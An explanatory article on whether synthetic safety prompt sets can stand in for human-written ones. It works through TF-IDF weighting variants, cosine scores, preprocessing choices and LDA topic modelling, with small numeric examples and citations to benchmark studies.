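# Comparing human-written and synthetic safety prompts: what TF-IDF similarity and topic-model agreement establish

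## What is being compared, and what would make a synthetic prompt set valid?

A safety prompt set is a collection of inputs researchers give a large language model to find out how it behaves when a request is dangerous or comes from somebody in danger. A prompt can be as short as one question, such as how to run a scam or how to hide from your parents that you have stopped eating. People wrote many of these prompts by hand, but language models now write a growing share of them. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023.

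A developer who publishes such a set has to give other people a reason to trust it, and one option is to compare it with a smaller set that people wrote. The human-written prompts are the reference set (many papers call it the gold set), the machine-written ones are the synthetic set, and the model that both are meant to test is the target model. The comparison usually uses two statistical methods. TF-IDF, which is used to compare vocabularies, gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and less weight the more texts contain it. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which is used to compare subjects, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. If the words and topics agree, the developer concludes that the synthetic set is a valid test. How well the comparison supports that conclusion depends a good deal on what "valid" means.

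### From prompts to a failure rate

To score a target model, a tester sends it every prompt in the set and marks each response acceptable or unacceptable. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, a system that generates fresh safety, security and privacy tests on demand, write the score of a model m on a prompt set D as a plain average:

s(m, D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ Eval(m, x), summed over every prompt x in D

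Here |D| is the number of prompts, and Eval(m, x) is 1 if the response to prompt x is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The failure rate, the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response, is 1 − s. A model that responds unsafely to 70 prompts out of 1,000 has a score of 0.93 and a failure rate of 7%.

Every prompt counts equally in this average, so the result depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. Suppose a target model fails on 20% of prompts about self-harm and 2% of prompts about fraud. Its failure rate is 11% on a set split evenly between the two subjects, but the same model's rate is 5.6% on a set with one self-harm prompt for every four fraud prompts. This is a decent argument for comparing topics to check whether a synthetic set has the same mix of subjects as the reference set.

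A safety test also needs a way to judge which responses are acceptable. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses an automatic evaluator to classify responses as violating or non-violating, because human review of every response would not scale. It uses a small number of human ratings to check and improve the evaluator. Other tests use finer grades. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had a language model grade responses to children's questions from 1 to 5, using a rubric from developmental psychology.

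### Why developers let a model write the prompts

The obvious reason to use synthetic prompts is that they cost less. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic and authentic questions for testing a chatbot that answers university students from a store of documents. The researchers had 1,851 synthetic questions but only 165 usable authentic ones, because a synthetic question costs almost nothing to generate and an authentic one requires a student willing to respond. This wasn't a safety test, but the same difference in cost applies to safety prompts.

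Synthetic generation also gives developers control, because they can ask a model for prompts in specific categories. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a Chinese and English safety benchmark, the researchers gave a model one harm label at a time and asked for ten prompts that together covered both languages, single questions and longer exchanges, and three levels of difficulty. A model acting as inspector then graded each prompt and rewrote the poor ones. For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the researchers had GPT-4o turn about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and money into general questions. They wanted a large and thematically consistent set, but they acknowledged that the model might introduce its own biases, so two researchers made the final selection.

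Sensitive subjects are another reason to use synthetic prompts, and in safety work they may be the strongest one. Real messages about eating disorders or drug use belong to people who did not write them for a benchmark. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) used no real users' data in its prompt set. A model wrote 40 candidate messages in each of four areas, including body image and substance use, and the researchers kept 20 per area.

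### The comparison procedure

The usual procedure runs in this order:

1. The developer writes or collects a reference set, often a small one.
2. A language model generates a larger set, commonly with some reference prompts in its instructions as examples. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, went from 17 human-written emotional prompts to 415 machine-written ones in this way.
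3. The developer compares words. One version pools each set into a single long document, computes TF-IDF weights for the words in it, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, a number from 0 (no weighted words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). For *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), the researchers did this with seven prompt collections, after capping the vocabulary at 5,000 words and dropping very common ones such as "the".
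4. The developer compares topics. A topic model gives each set its topic proportions, the share of the set that falls under each topic, and a divergence then measures how far apart the two lists of shares are. The usual choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in bits runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. In *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* (2024), the researchers compared real and machine-written online discussions by this measure, though a ready-made Google classifier assigned their topics and not LDA.
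5. The developer reports that the sets agree, and offers the agreement as evidence that the synthetic set is sound.

A generator given the reference prompts in step 2 will tend to reuse their words, so some of the agreement in step 3 comes from how the synthetic prompts were generated.

Step 5 is an inference that needs careful checking, and *DiveR-CT* (2024) makes one of the same kind. The paper presents an automated method for generating red-teaming queries, which are deliberate attempts to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour. The researchers compared these queries with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset they describe as manually curated, using BLEU and MS-Jaccard. Both measures count short runs of words that two collections share, and they are related to the TF-IDF check but not the same as it. At matched levels of attack success, DiveR-CT's queries overlapped more with the curated set than those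 of the rival methods did, and the researchers concluded that the queries were closer to expert-written ones "in quality and diversity".

One exception was a zero-shot method, which asks a model for queries without further training. Its queries matched the curated set even more closely but provoked unsafe responses far less often, so the researchers set it aside as not comparable. That seems a fair decision for their purposes, but it means that the queries closest in wording to the curated set were markedly worse at what red-teaming queries are meant to do, and the overlap score did not show this.

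Researchers outside safety work have drawn the same inference from TF-IDF itself. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes machine-generated test items for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the TF-IDF cosine between one of the generated sets and the main human benchmark was about 0.025. The researchers took this, together with a second score that compares meanings, to confirm that their items "share both lexical and semantic patterns" with standard benchmarks, but a cosine that low could just as easily support the opposite conclusion.

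### Content, construct and criterion validity

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a test's results. A dataset is therefore not valid by itself, because the same prompts and scores can support one interpretation and fail to support another. For example, *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) states that scores on QH-Bench, its benchmark of synthetic scenarios about Chinese adolescents, describe how models respond to those scenarios. It says the scores do not establish that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised, which a parent might well want to know.

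Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents have also found that validity depends on how the data will be used. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes SSDataBench, a framework that tests whether the statistics of synthetic respondents match those of a population. Its designers argue that predicting individual people's answers should not be the central test for such data. Someone who wanted to make those predictions would need different evidence about the same data.

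So a developer has to say what the scores are supposed to mean and then argue for that interpretation with evidence, which is traditionally divided into three kinds.

*Content validity* is the extent to which the prompts cover the domain the test is meant to assess. A child-safety set that contained only requests with obvious warning signs would lack it. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six models and found that good performance in recognised harm categories did not reliably carry over to requests that looked harmless, such as a child's request for entertainment recommendations. With most of the models, adding one loaded word ("explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar") reduced the unsafe behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the added word may also change what the user is asking for, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate a model's sensitivity to words from its understanding of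 the request. If a reference set and a synthetic set both rely on loaded words, they will look alike in a word comparison and leave out the same harmless-looking requests.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which scores reflect the property the tester means to measure (the construct). Deniz and colleagues found a leaderboard whose single "safety" score averaged nine tests. Seven checked whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two checked whether its output contains harmful language. All nine could be called safety tests, but their average did not measure a single property. The researchers compared the leaderboard's ranking of models with a ranking on freshly generated adversarial prompts, using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). With all nine tests in the average, τ was −0.016, essentially no relation. With only the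 seven refusal tests, it was 0.670.

*Criterion validity* is how well the scores agree with an outside measure, such as how often a chatbot fails its actual users. Such evidence is hard to get, but Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Beyond Simulations*. They reran four published safety evaluations and audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental health support chatbot. On eating-disorder prompts, that chatbot produced harmful content 8.4% of the time, against 54.0% for general-purpose models. In the real conversations, clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent that had drawn no intervention. The two results are consistent, but the audit covered only one chatbot, so it can't show whether the benchmarks rank different systems correctly. Four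 of the six authors also work for the company that makes the chatbot.

### Four things that "similar" can mean

"A synthetic set is similar to a reference set" can be any of at least four different claims.

Similarity between prompt sets can mean that they share vocabulary, which is what TF-IDF and cosine similarity measure. Vocabulary reflects many things besides safety. Of the seven collections compared in the *Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, the two most similar were OASST1 and ShareGPT, which the survey attributes to both consisting of conversations between people and chatbots. The highest-weighted word in another collection, Self-Instruct, was "output", which comes from the layout of its items. Sets that share vocabulary can also differ visibly. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares 51 human search queries with 31 machine-written ones. The researchers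 took a balanced spread of common terms as a sign that the synthetic queries captured some aspects of real ones, but in the same analysis they found that the real queries were shorter and asked more "what" questions.

It can mean that the sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions, which is the claim that LDA and a divergence measure address. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, the authentic and synthetic student questions concerned the same university, but class schedules made up 27.0% of the authentic questions and 8.3% of the synthetic ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two category distributions was 0.203 bits. The researchers sorted the questions into fixed categories, so these figures don't depend on a topic model. Comparing subjects matters because machine-written answers can be as varied as human ones and still dwell on different topics, according to *Synthetic Consumer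 Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

It can mean that the sets make the same kind of request. The questions "How can I tell if someone has put a tracker on my car?" and "How can I put a tracker on someone's car so they can't tell?" share most of their words and their whole subject, but a safe model should treat them very differently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) describes a dataset with this structure, in which each group contains a benign, a malicious and a dual-use prompt (one that could serve either purpose) on a single topic. Four human annotators agreed in every case that the prompts in a group had the same underlying topic and that the benign and malicious ones had the intents they were supposed to have. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a study of the stories that different models write, includes the general caution that two prompts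 can be close in meaning without being the same task.

People can check this claim by reading the prompts. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, annotators ranked prompts by how plausibly a real user could have typed them, and separately judged whether each one had its intended topic, intent and stance. MLCommons had fifteen volunteers each check 30 to 50 prompts for realism before using them in *AILuminate*.

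Finally, it can mean that the target model has about the same failure rate on both sets, or that several target models rank in the same order on both. This is often what a developer most needs, since the synthetic set is meant to stand in for the reference set. It is also logically separate from the other claims. Two sets could produce the same 7% failure rate even if the model fails on self-harm prompts in one and on fraud prompts in the other.

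*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates intrinsic evaluation, which examines the data directly, from extrinsic evaluation, which examines what happens when a model uses the data. The word check and the topic check are both intrinsic. They use only the text of the prompts, so they can provide direct evidence about vocabulary and subjects. Neither includes a judgement of what a prompt asks for, and a developer can complete both without running the target model.

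## How does TF-IDF similarity work, and what changes the score?

A TF-IDF comparison turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and then measures the angle between two lists. Most of the steps involve a choice. In the small example below, changing only the formula moves the score from 0 to 1.

### From words to weights

The first step is tokenising, or splitting the text into words. *Feature extraction*, a section of the manual for the popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a default tokeniser that keeps only words of two or more letters, so it drops "I". The developer can then delete stop words, common words like "the" and "and" that supposedly carry little information. The software counts the remaining words and stores the counts, but not the word order, in a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary.

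Raw counts give the most influence to words that turn up everywhere. The usual correction is inverse document frequency (IDF), which City, University of London's *Inverse Document Frequency* traces to a 1972 paper by Karen Spärck Jones. Stanford NLP's *Inverse document frequency*, a page from an information-retrieval textbook, defines it for a word t as:

idf(t) = ln(N / df(t))

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain t. The textbook shows why IDF counts documents instead of occurrences with an example from a collection of Reuters news stories. "Try" and "insurance" occur almost equally often (10,422 and 10,440 times), but "try" appears in 8,760 stories and "insurance" in only 3,997, so finding "insurance" in a story narrows down the story's subject more than finding "try" does. The TF-IDF weight of a word in a document is its count there multiplied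 by its IDF.

By default, scikit-learn uses a smoothed version:

idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

In the smoothed formula, the 1s inside the logarithm act like an extra document that contains every word once, which prevents division by zero. The 1 added outside the logarithm affects comparisons of prompt sets more, because it gives a word that occurs in every document a weight of 1 instead of the textbook ln(1) = 0.

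The last step is the cosine. For two vectors a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The numerator of the cosine grows when the same words have weight in both texts. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it removes the effect of size. If a developer duplicated every prompt in a set, all its counts would double and the cosine would stay the same. This helps when comparing a reference set of 50 prompts with a synthetic set of 5,000.

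### One pair of sets, five scores

Suppose a developer pools each prompt set into a single document, and only four different words remain across the two documents after preprocessing. Both sets contain "dose" three times and "alcohol" twice. The human set also contains "mum" twice, while the synthetic set contains "medication" twice. If the words are ordered dose, alcohol, mum, medication, the count vectors are (3, 2, 2, 0) for the human set and (3, 2, 0, 2) for the synthetic set.

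With raw counts, the numerator is 3×3 + 2×2 = 13. Each vector has length √(9 + 4 + 4) = √17, so the cosine is 13/17 = 0.765.

With smoothed weights, "dose" and "alcohol" each have a weight of ln(3/3) + 1 = 1 because they occur in both documents. "Mum" and "medication" each occur in only one document, so their weight is ln(3/2) + 1 = 1.405 and their counts of 2 become 2.811. The numerator is still 13, but the squared length of each vector rises to 9 + 4 + 7.90 = 20.90, so the cosine falls to 13/20.90 = 0.622.

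With textbook weights the cosine is 0. There are only two documents, so every word the sets share occurs in both of them and gets a weight of ln(2/2) = 0. All the remaining weight falls on words that the other set lacks, and those contribute nothing to the numerator. This has nothing to do with the four words in the example. The textbook formula gives 0 for any two pooled sets, whether they share 1% of their vocabulary or 99%. (If they share all of it, every weight is 0 and the cosine is 0/0, which is undefined.)

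scikit-learn gives a second "textbook" formula, ln(N / (1 + df)), as the standard definition. With two documents, it has the reverse effect. Words in only one set get ln(2/2) = 0, so only shared words affect the score. Shared words get ln(2/3) = −0.405, and the minus signs cancel when the weights are multiplied. The two sets use "dose" and "alcohol" equally often, so they score as identical.

| Weight given to a word | Words in both sets | Words in one set | Cosine |
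|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw counts) | 1 | 1 | 0.765 |
| ln((1 + N)/(1 + df)) + 1 | 1 | 1.405 | 0.622 |
| ln(N/df) + 1 | 1 | 1.693 | 0.531 |
| ln(N/df) | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| ln(N/(1 + df)) | −0.405 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is what scikit-learn computes with smoothing turned off. FreeDiscovery's *Feature extraction*, the manual for another text-analysis library, also lists several ways to adjust the counts, such as replacing each count with 1 + ln(count) so that repetition matters less. With smoothed weights, this lowers the example's score from 0.622 to 0.562.

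These formulas suit document retrieval, the problem Spärck Jones was working on, where a collection may hold thousands of documents and the variants rank words in much the same way. They work poorly when N is 2. Even the smoothed formula can then produce only two weights, 1 and 1.405, so a pooled "TF-IDF" score for two sets is close to a plain comparison of word frequencies.

### Pooled sets, pairs of prompts and nearest neighbours

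Pooling is one way to set up the comparison, and it tests whether two sets use the same words in the same overall proportions. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* pooled seven collections of between 956 and 181,577 prompts and listed the three heaviest words in each. In Self-Instruct, the layout word "output" had a weight of 0.766. If the vectors have a length of 1, as they do by default in scikit-learn, "output" accounts for 0.766² = 59% of the collection's squared length. The cosine between Self-Instruct and a collection that never used "output" could then not exceed √(1 − 0.766²) = 0.64, even if all the other words had the same relative weights.

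A safety developer whose generator puts "Scenario:" in front of every prompt has the same problem and should strip such labels before comparing prompts. Ordinary phrasing can have a similar effect. The words with the highest weights in the survey's medical collection were "old" (0.427), "year" (0.367) and "patient" (0.256), presumably because so many of its questions open with a patient's age. A set of medical questions written in the first person could cover the same illnesses and still score much lower.

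Pooling also discards the boundaries between prompts, so moving every mention of alcohol from prompts about medication to prompts about parties would not change the score. Long prompts have more influence than short ones. Ten prompts of 500 words add 5,000 words to the pool, while ninety prompts of ten words add 900.

The second design keeps the prompts separate, computes a cosine for every pair of one human and one synthetic prompt, and averages the results. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) compares real and machine-written posts this way, but uses embeddings (vectors from a neural network that place texts with similar meanings close together) instead of TF-IDF weights. The average measures how much a randomly chosen human text resembles a randomly chosen synthetic one.

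TF-IDF usually gives two short prompts a very low similarity score. "Can I drink while taking antibiotics?" and "Is it safe to have wine with amoxicillin?" express the same worry but share no words, so their cosine similarity is 0. Two prompts of six equally weighted words each, with two words in common, score 2/6 = 0.33. In an example from the scikit-learn manual, 10,000 short texts such as emails might use 100,000 different words in total, while each text uses between 100 and 1,000. More than 99% of the entries in such vectors are typically zero, and most safety prompts are much shorter than an email. According to the manual, TF-IDF values for very short texts are also likely to be noisy, and recording only whether a word occurs is more stable.

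Human prompts can also get low scores like these when compared with each other. Suppose each word occurrence in the four-word example is a separate one-word prompt, giving seven human and seven synthetic prompts. Two prompts then have a cosine of 1 if they consist of the same word and 0 otherwise. Of the 49 human-synthetic pairs, 13 match, for an average of 0.265. Of the 21 pairs of human prompts, 5 match, for an average of 0.238. So although 0.265 looks low, these synthetic prompts resemble the human ones slightly more than the human ones resemble each other.

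If every prompt vector has a length of 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the dot product of the two sets' average vectors. Prompts in a varied set point in many directions, so their average vector is short and the score is low, even if the other set varies in the same way. An exact copy of the human set in the example would score only 17/49 = 0.347 against the original. A synthetic set that only repeated "dose" would score 3/7 = 0.429, because three of the seven human prompts are "dose". The average over pairs can therefore give a repetitive synthetic set a higher score than an exact copy of the human set.

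This also affects how to read the TF-IDF cosine of about 0.025 in *Learning What to Fail On*. A pooled score that low, with smoothed weights, would mean that the machine-generated and human test items shared almost no vocabulary, whereas an average that low over pairs of short items might be quite ordinary. Only a baseline (the score that the same procedure gives for sets whose relation is already known) could show whether it is.

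A nearest-neighbour comparison avoids most of this dilution. For each synthetic prompt, the developer finds the most similar human prompt and keeps only that score. In the one-word example, five of the seven synthetic prompts have an exact match, so the average is 0.714. These scores measure how closely each synthetic prompt resembles something a person wrote. To measure coverage, the developer starts from the human prompts instead and checks whether each has a counterpart in the synthetic set. Both directions happen to give 0.714 here, but for the set that repeats "dose", the average is 1 starting from the synthetic prompts and 0.429 starting from the human ones.

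*Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* includes a version of this design. The researchers compared each synthetic post with all the real ones and counted a match if the cosine was above 0.8, or between 0.6 and 0.8 for a looser standard. The paper calls the result a "recall count", but because the comparison starts from the synthetic posts, it can't show how many real posts have no synthetic counterpart.

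The *Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* computed TF-IDF vectors for 6,000 real prompts, 1,200 from each of five domains such as medicine and coding. Assigning each prompt to the domain with the nearest average vector was correct for 91.5% of prompts. The survey also ran k-means, an algorithm that groups texts by distance without using domain labels. Only 39.6% of prompts landed in a group where their own domain was the most common one. With embeddings instead of TF-IDF vectors, both figures were about 92%. These results suggest that word weights carry a lot of information about a domain as a whole, but that the distances between individual prompts are a much weaker guide to which ones belong together.

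### Top keywords and class-based TF-IDF

All of these designs produce a single number, which can show that two sets differ but not how. A developer can instead find which words are characteristic of each set by listing the words with the highest TF-IDF weights in each and comparing the lists.

Class-based TF-IDF (c-TF-IDF) is a weighting for this purpose. It treats each set, or class, as a unit and replaces document frequency with the word's total frequency across all classes. The version in Heppell, Bakir and Bontcheva (2024), in *Lying Blindly*, is

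W(t, c) = √p(t, c) × ln(1 + A / f(t))

where p(t, c) is the share of the words in class c that are t, A is the average number of words per class, and f(t) is the number of times t occurs in all classes together. The square root reduces the influence of very frequent words. Since A / f(t) is always positive, shared words never drop to zero, and the formula is safe to use with only two sets.

In the four-word example, A is 7. The weights in the human set are 0.80 for "mum", 0.54 for "alcohol" and 0.51 for "dose". "Dose" is the most common word but has the lowest weight because the synthetic set uses it just as much. Likewise, "medication" has the highest weight in the synthetic set. A developer who looked only at the top keyword of each set would find no overlap, although five of every seven words in one set have a match in the other. The cosine similarity between the full c-TF-IDF vectors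 is 0.459.

Heppell and colleagues used c-TF-IDF to compare 282 false or dubious claims about the war in Ukraine, taken from fact-checkers' articles, with two sets of 282 claims by ChatGPT. One ChatGPT set was about the war in general and the other about a particular massacre. After removing stop words, they listed the top 1% of words in each set. The human list included "president", "trump", "biden" and "putin", along with "video", "photo", "shows" and "says". The general ChatGPT list included "government", "conflict", "crimea", "annexation" and "separatists", and shared only "ukraine" with the human list. The massacre list had no words in common with the human list.

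The researchers used the keyword lists to find some specific differences. ChatGPT's claims never referred to an individual, even by office, and never mentioned a photo or a video. Its claims about the war in general also drew heavily on the events of 2014, because its training data ended before the 2022 invasion. The average claim was about the same length in all three sets (19 to 21 tokens), so comparing lengths would not have revealed these differences. For somebody trying to improve a synthetic set, knowing that it contains no named people is more useful than any cosine similarity score. However, keyword lists magnify differences because a word's c-TF-IDF weight depends partly on how rare the word is in the other sets, so two quite similar sets can have quite different lists.

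### Stop words, word forms and vocabulary limits

Preprocessing can matter as much as the formula. Scikit-learn offers a list of 318 English stop words. The tutorial *Stop Words* (2021) prints every tenth entry, including "none", "nobody", "should", "enough" and "more". The full list also contains "not", "without" and "how". Removing every word on the list leaves the same words in "Can I take this medication with alcohol?" and "Can I take this medication without alcohol?", so their cosine similarity is 1. The same is true of "How do people hide self-harm?" and "Why do people hide self-harm?". A language model should probably treat the two questions in each pair differently, but TF-IDF cannot distinguish them once the stop words are removed.

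A different stop word list would give different results. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, examined 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. Together the lists contained 2,066 different words, but only 64 were on more than 80% of the lists, and 1,396 were on fewer than a tenth. Most lists included "not". Scikit-learn's maintainers could not justify their choice of list and did not know how it had been compiled. At the time it included "cry", which is highly informative in a set of messages from distressed users. Scikit-learn removes stop words only if the user asks for it, and its manual now warns about problems with the list.

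A stop-word list can also be incompatible with the tokeniser. Nothman and colleagues point out that scikit-learn's default tokeniser splits words at apostrophes, but its stop-word list doesn't account for the resulting fragments. "Doesn't" therefore becomes "doesn", while "does not" becomes "does", because the list contains "not" but lacks "does". TF-IDF then treats two forms of the same phrase as unrelated words. This could easily separate human from synthetic prompts, since Heppell and colleagues found that ChatGPT's claims were more formal than the human ones and lacked contractions. The same gap in the list may explain why "does" was among the three highest-weighted words in OASST1, one of the seven collections surveyed, even though the researchers had removed English stop words.

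Stemming, which reduces words to a common root, usually raises scores. Suppose the synthetic set in the four-word example contained "doses" where the human set had "dose". Without stemming, "alcohol" would be the only shared word, and the smoothed cosine would drop from 0.622 to 0.135. Stemming would restore it to 0.622. Stemming doesn't match synonyms, though. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that human writers tend to use "important", while language models also use a range of alternatives like "crucial", "significant" and "authoritative". If the same is true of prompts, it will lower the score without any change in what the prompts ask for.

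Adding pairs of neighbouring words to the vocabulary usually lowers the score, because a pair is harder to match than a single word. Pairs also capture a little of the word order that single-word counts lose. The scikit-learn manual gives the example of "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?", which have identical word counts. When word pairs are counted as well, each sentence has nine entries, seven of them shared, and the cosine on raw counts falls from 1 to 7/9 = 0.778.

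Limiting the size of the vocabulary also affects the score. A limit normally keeps the words with the highest total counts and often drops words that only one set uses. With a limit of two words, the four-word example keeps "dose" and "alcohol" and scores 1. The survey applied a 5,000-word limit across seven collections of very different sizes. One of them, ShareGPT, supplied 56% of all the prompts, so if the limit worked in the normal way, the largest collections had the most influence on which words were kept. In a safety comparison, rare slang for drugs or self-harm would be among the first words dropped, and those may be the words that best distinguish human-written prompts from synthetic ones.

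### Where the document frequencies come from

IDF weights depend on the collection used to count document frequencies, which doesn't have to be the two prompt sets pooled together. Stanford NLP gives the example of a collection about the car industry, where almost every document contains "auto", so the word does little to distinguish them. The same would be true of "medication" in a set of prompts about medicines. If the developer took the weights from general web text, where "medication" is much rarer, the word would get more weight and any two sets of prompts about medicines would look more alike.

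Rarity can also be misleading when the collection uses different language from the people writing the prompts. *High IDF doesn't always mean relevant search* (2026), a blog post about search engines, gives the example of a medical collection that nearly always uses "myocardial infarction". "Heart attack" gets a high weight because it is rare there, although it is a general phrase to the public. A developer who took document frequencies from clinical notes would likewise give extra weight to everyday phrases.

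The textbook formula no longer gives a score of 0 if the document frequencies come from individual prompts. In the 14 one-word prompts from earlier, "dose" occurs in 6, "alcohol" in 4, and "mum" and "medication" in 2 each. When the developer applies the resulting weights to the pooled counts, the textbook formula gives 0.457. The smoothed formula gives 0.626, almost the same as before, and this stability is a decent reason to prefer it.

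Building the vocabulary from the reference set alone causes a less visible problem. scikit-learn ignores any word that was absent from the texts it used to build the vocabulary. In the four-word example, scikit-learn would drop "medication", the synthetic vector would shrink to (3, 2, 0), and the cosine would rise from 0.622 to 0.874. The score would stay at 0.874 even if the synthetic set added a thousand words that no human prompt contains. Building the vocabulary from both sets avoids this.

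## How does latent Dirichlet allocation find topics in two prompt sets?

"Can I drink while taking antibiotics?" and "Is it safe to have wine with amoxicillin?" have a TF-IDF similarity of 0 because they share no words. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) can still assign both to the same topics if enough other prompts use "drink" alongside "wine" and "antibiotics" alongside "amoxicillin". It infers topics from the words that occur together in the prompts, without labels. It then gives each prompt a share of each topic, such as 80% medicines and 20% alcohol. A developer can average these shares over each prompt set and compare the averages.

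### The model

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, described LDA as a generative model, meaning a recipe that could in principle have produced the texts. Nobody writes this way, but the recipe defines what the software has to estimate. For a collection with K topics, it goes like this:

1. For each topic, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary. A topic about medicines might give "dose" 5% and "football" almost nothing.
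2. For each text, draw its topic proportions, such as 80% medicines and 20% alcohol.
3. For each word in the text, draw a topic according to those proportions.
4. Draw the word itself from that topic's word probabilities.

The draws in steps 1 and 2 come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. For the topic proportions in step 2, a parameter a, the prior weight, controls how even the shares tend to be. If a is 1, every possible mix of topics is equally likely. If a is far below 1, one topic dominates most texts, and if it is far above 1, most texts contain all the topics in nearly equal amounts. A second prior weight, b, controls how even the word probabilities in step 1 tend to be.

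Papers often use α and β for these weights, but *PRISM-GEP* notes that β stands for the topics' word probabilities in the original formulation and for the prior weight in much of the later software.

### Fitting the model to real prompts

A developer starts with the words and has to work backwards to the topics. An exact calculation is intractable, so software approximates it, often by Gibbs sampling. *Identifying biological concepts from a protein-related corpus with a probabilistic topic model* sets out the procedure:

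1. Assign every word in every text to a random topic.
2. Take one word, ignore its current topic, and draw a new one based on the assignments of all the other words. Do this for each word in turn.
3. Repeat step 2 until the assignments settle into a stable pattern. This period is the burn-in.
4. Collect samples of the assignments from then on.

In step 2, the probability of choosing topic k for a word w is proportional to

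(n_k + a) × (m_kw + b) / (m_k + Vb)

Here n_k is the number of other words in the same prompt that currently belong to topic k. Across the collection, m_kw is the number of times w belongs to topic k, and m_k is the total number of word occurrences in topic k. V is the vocabulary size. The part before the multiplication sign is larger for topics that are already common in the prompt, and the part after it is larger for topics in which w is common.

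Suppose there are two topics, medicines and parties, and the software has reached the word "dose" in a four-word prompt. Of the other three words, two are currently assigned to medicines and one to parties. Across the collection, each topic has 200 words, including 20 uses of "dose" in medicines and 2 in parties. Let a be 0.1, b be 0.01 and V be 1,000. The formula gives 2.1 × 20.01/210 = 0.200 for medicines and 1.1 × 2.01/210 = 0.0105 for parties. The software then picks a topic for "dose" at random, with a 95% chance of medicines and a 5% chance of parties.

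Once the assignments have settled, the estimated share of topic k in a prompt is

(n_k + a) / (n + Ka)

where n is the number of words in the prompt and n_k now counts all of its words that belong to topic k. If "dose" went to medicines, the example prompt has three words in that topic and one in parties, so its proportions are 3.1/4.2 = 74% and 1.1/4.2 = 26%. Without the prior weight they would be 75% and 25%. The adjustment is tiny here, but it grows when prompts are short or K is large.

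Blei and colleagues used a different approximation, variational inference. It replaces the exact probability distribution, which is too complicated to compute, with a simpler one that it adjusts to match the exact one as closely as possible. The software alternates between updating each text's topic proportions and updating the topics. This is optimisation rather than random sampling, but the result can still depend on the starting point.

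### Four ways to put two sets into one topic space

Topic proportions are comparable only if "topic 3" means the same thing in both sets. LDA numbers its topics arbitrarily, so a developer can't fit a separate model to each set and compare the proportions of topics with the same number.

The simplest solution is to fit one model to both sets together. *Unequal Voices* (2025) uses a common list of topics to compare the text that language models write about people with different identities. It measures the divergence between two groups' topic distributions and uses permutation tests to find which individual topics are more common for one group. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. The topics came from BERTopic, a newer kind of topic model, but the same tests would work with LDA.

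When one prompt set is much larger than the other, fitting LDA to both together can hide a subject that the larger set lacks. Suppose a developer combines 50 human-written prompts with 950 synthetic ones of similar length, and five of the human-written prompts are about eating disorders. Those five are 10% of the human-written set but 0.5% of the combined collection. With 20 topics, the average topic covers 5% of the words, so eating disorders are unlikely to get their own topic, and LDA will probably fold them into a broader health topic. If the synthetic set has many health prompts but none about eating disorders, the two sets can still have the same share of the health topic.

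The developer could draw 50 synthetic prompts at random, fit the model to these and the 50 human-written prompts, and repeat with fresh draws. This gives the two sets equal influence, but 100 prompts is very little text for a topic model.

A joint fit can also exaggerate differences between the two sets, because LDA groups words that occur together, whatever the reason. If the generator often uses words like "crucial" and "significant" in the same prompts, those words may form a topic that is common in the synthetic set and rare in the reference set, even if both sets cover the same subjects.

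A developer can also fit the model to the human-written prompts and apply it to the synthetic ones. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACTG-ARL* to evaluate synthetic scientific abstracts. They fitted a 50-topic model (FASTopic, not LDA) to real training data, then applied it to the synthetic abstracts and to real abstracts they had held out. Holding some out matters because topics tend to suit the texts they came from, so the reference set has an advantage if the same prompts are used both to fit the topics and to compare with the synthetic set. However, a reference set of 50 prompts is hard to split.

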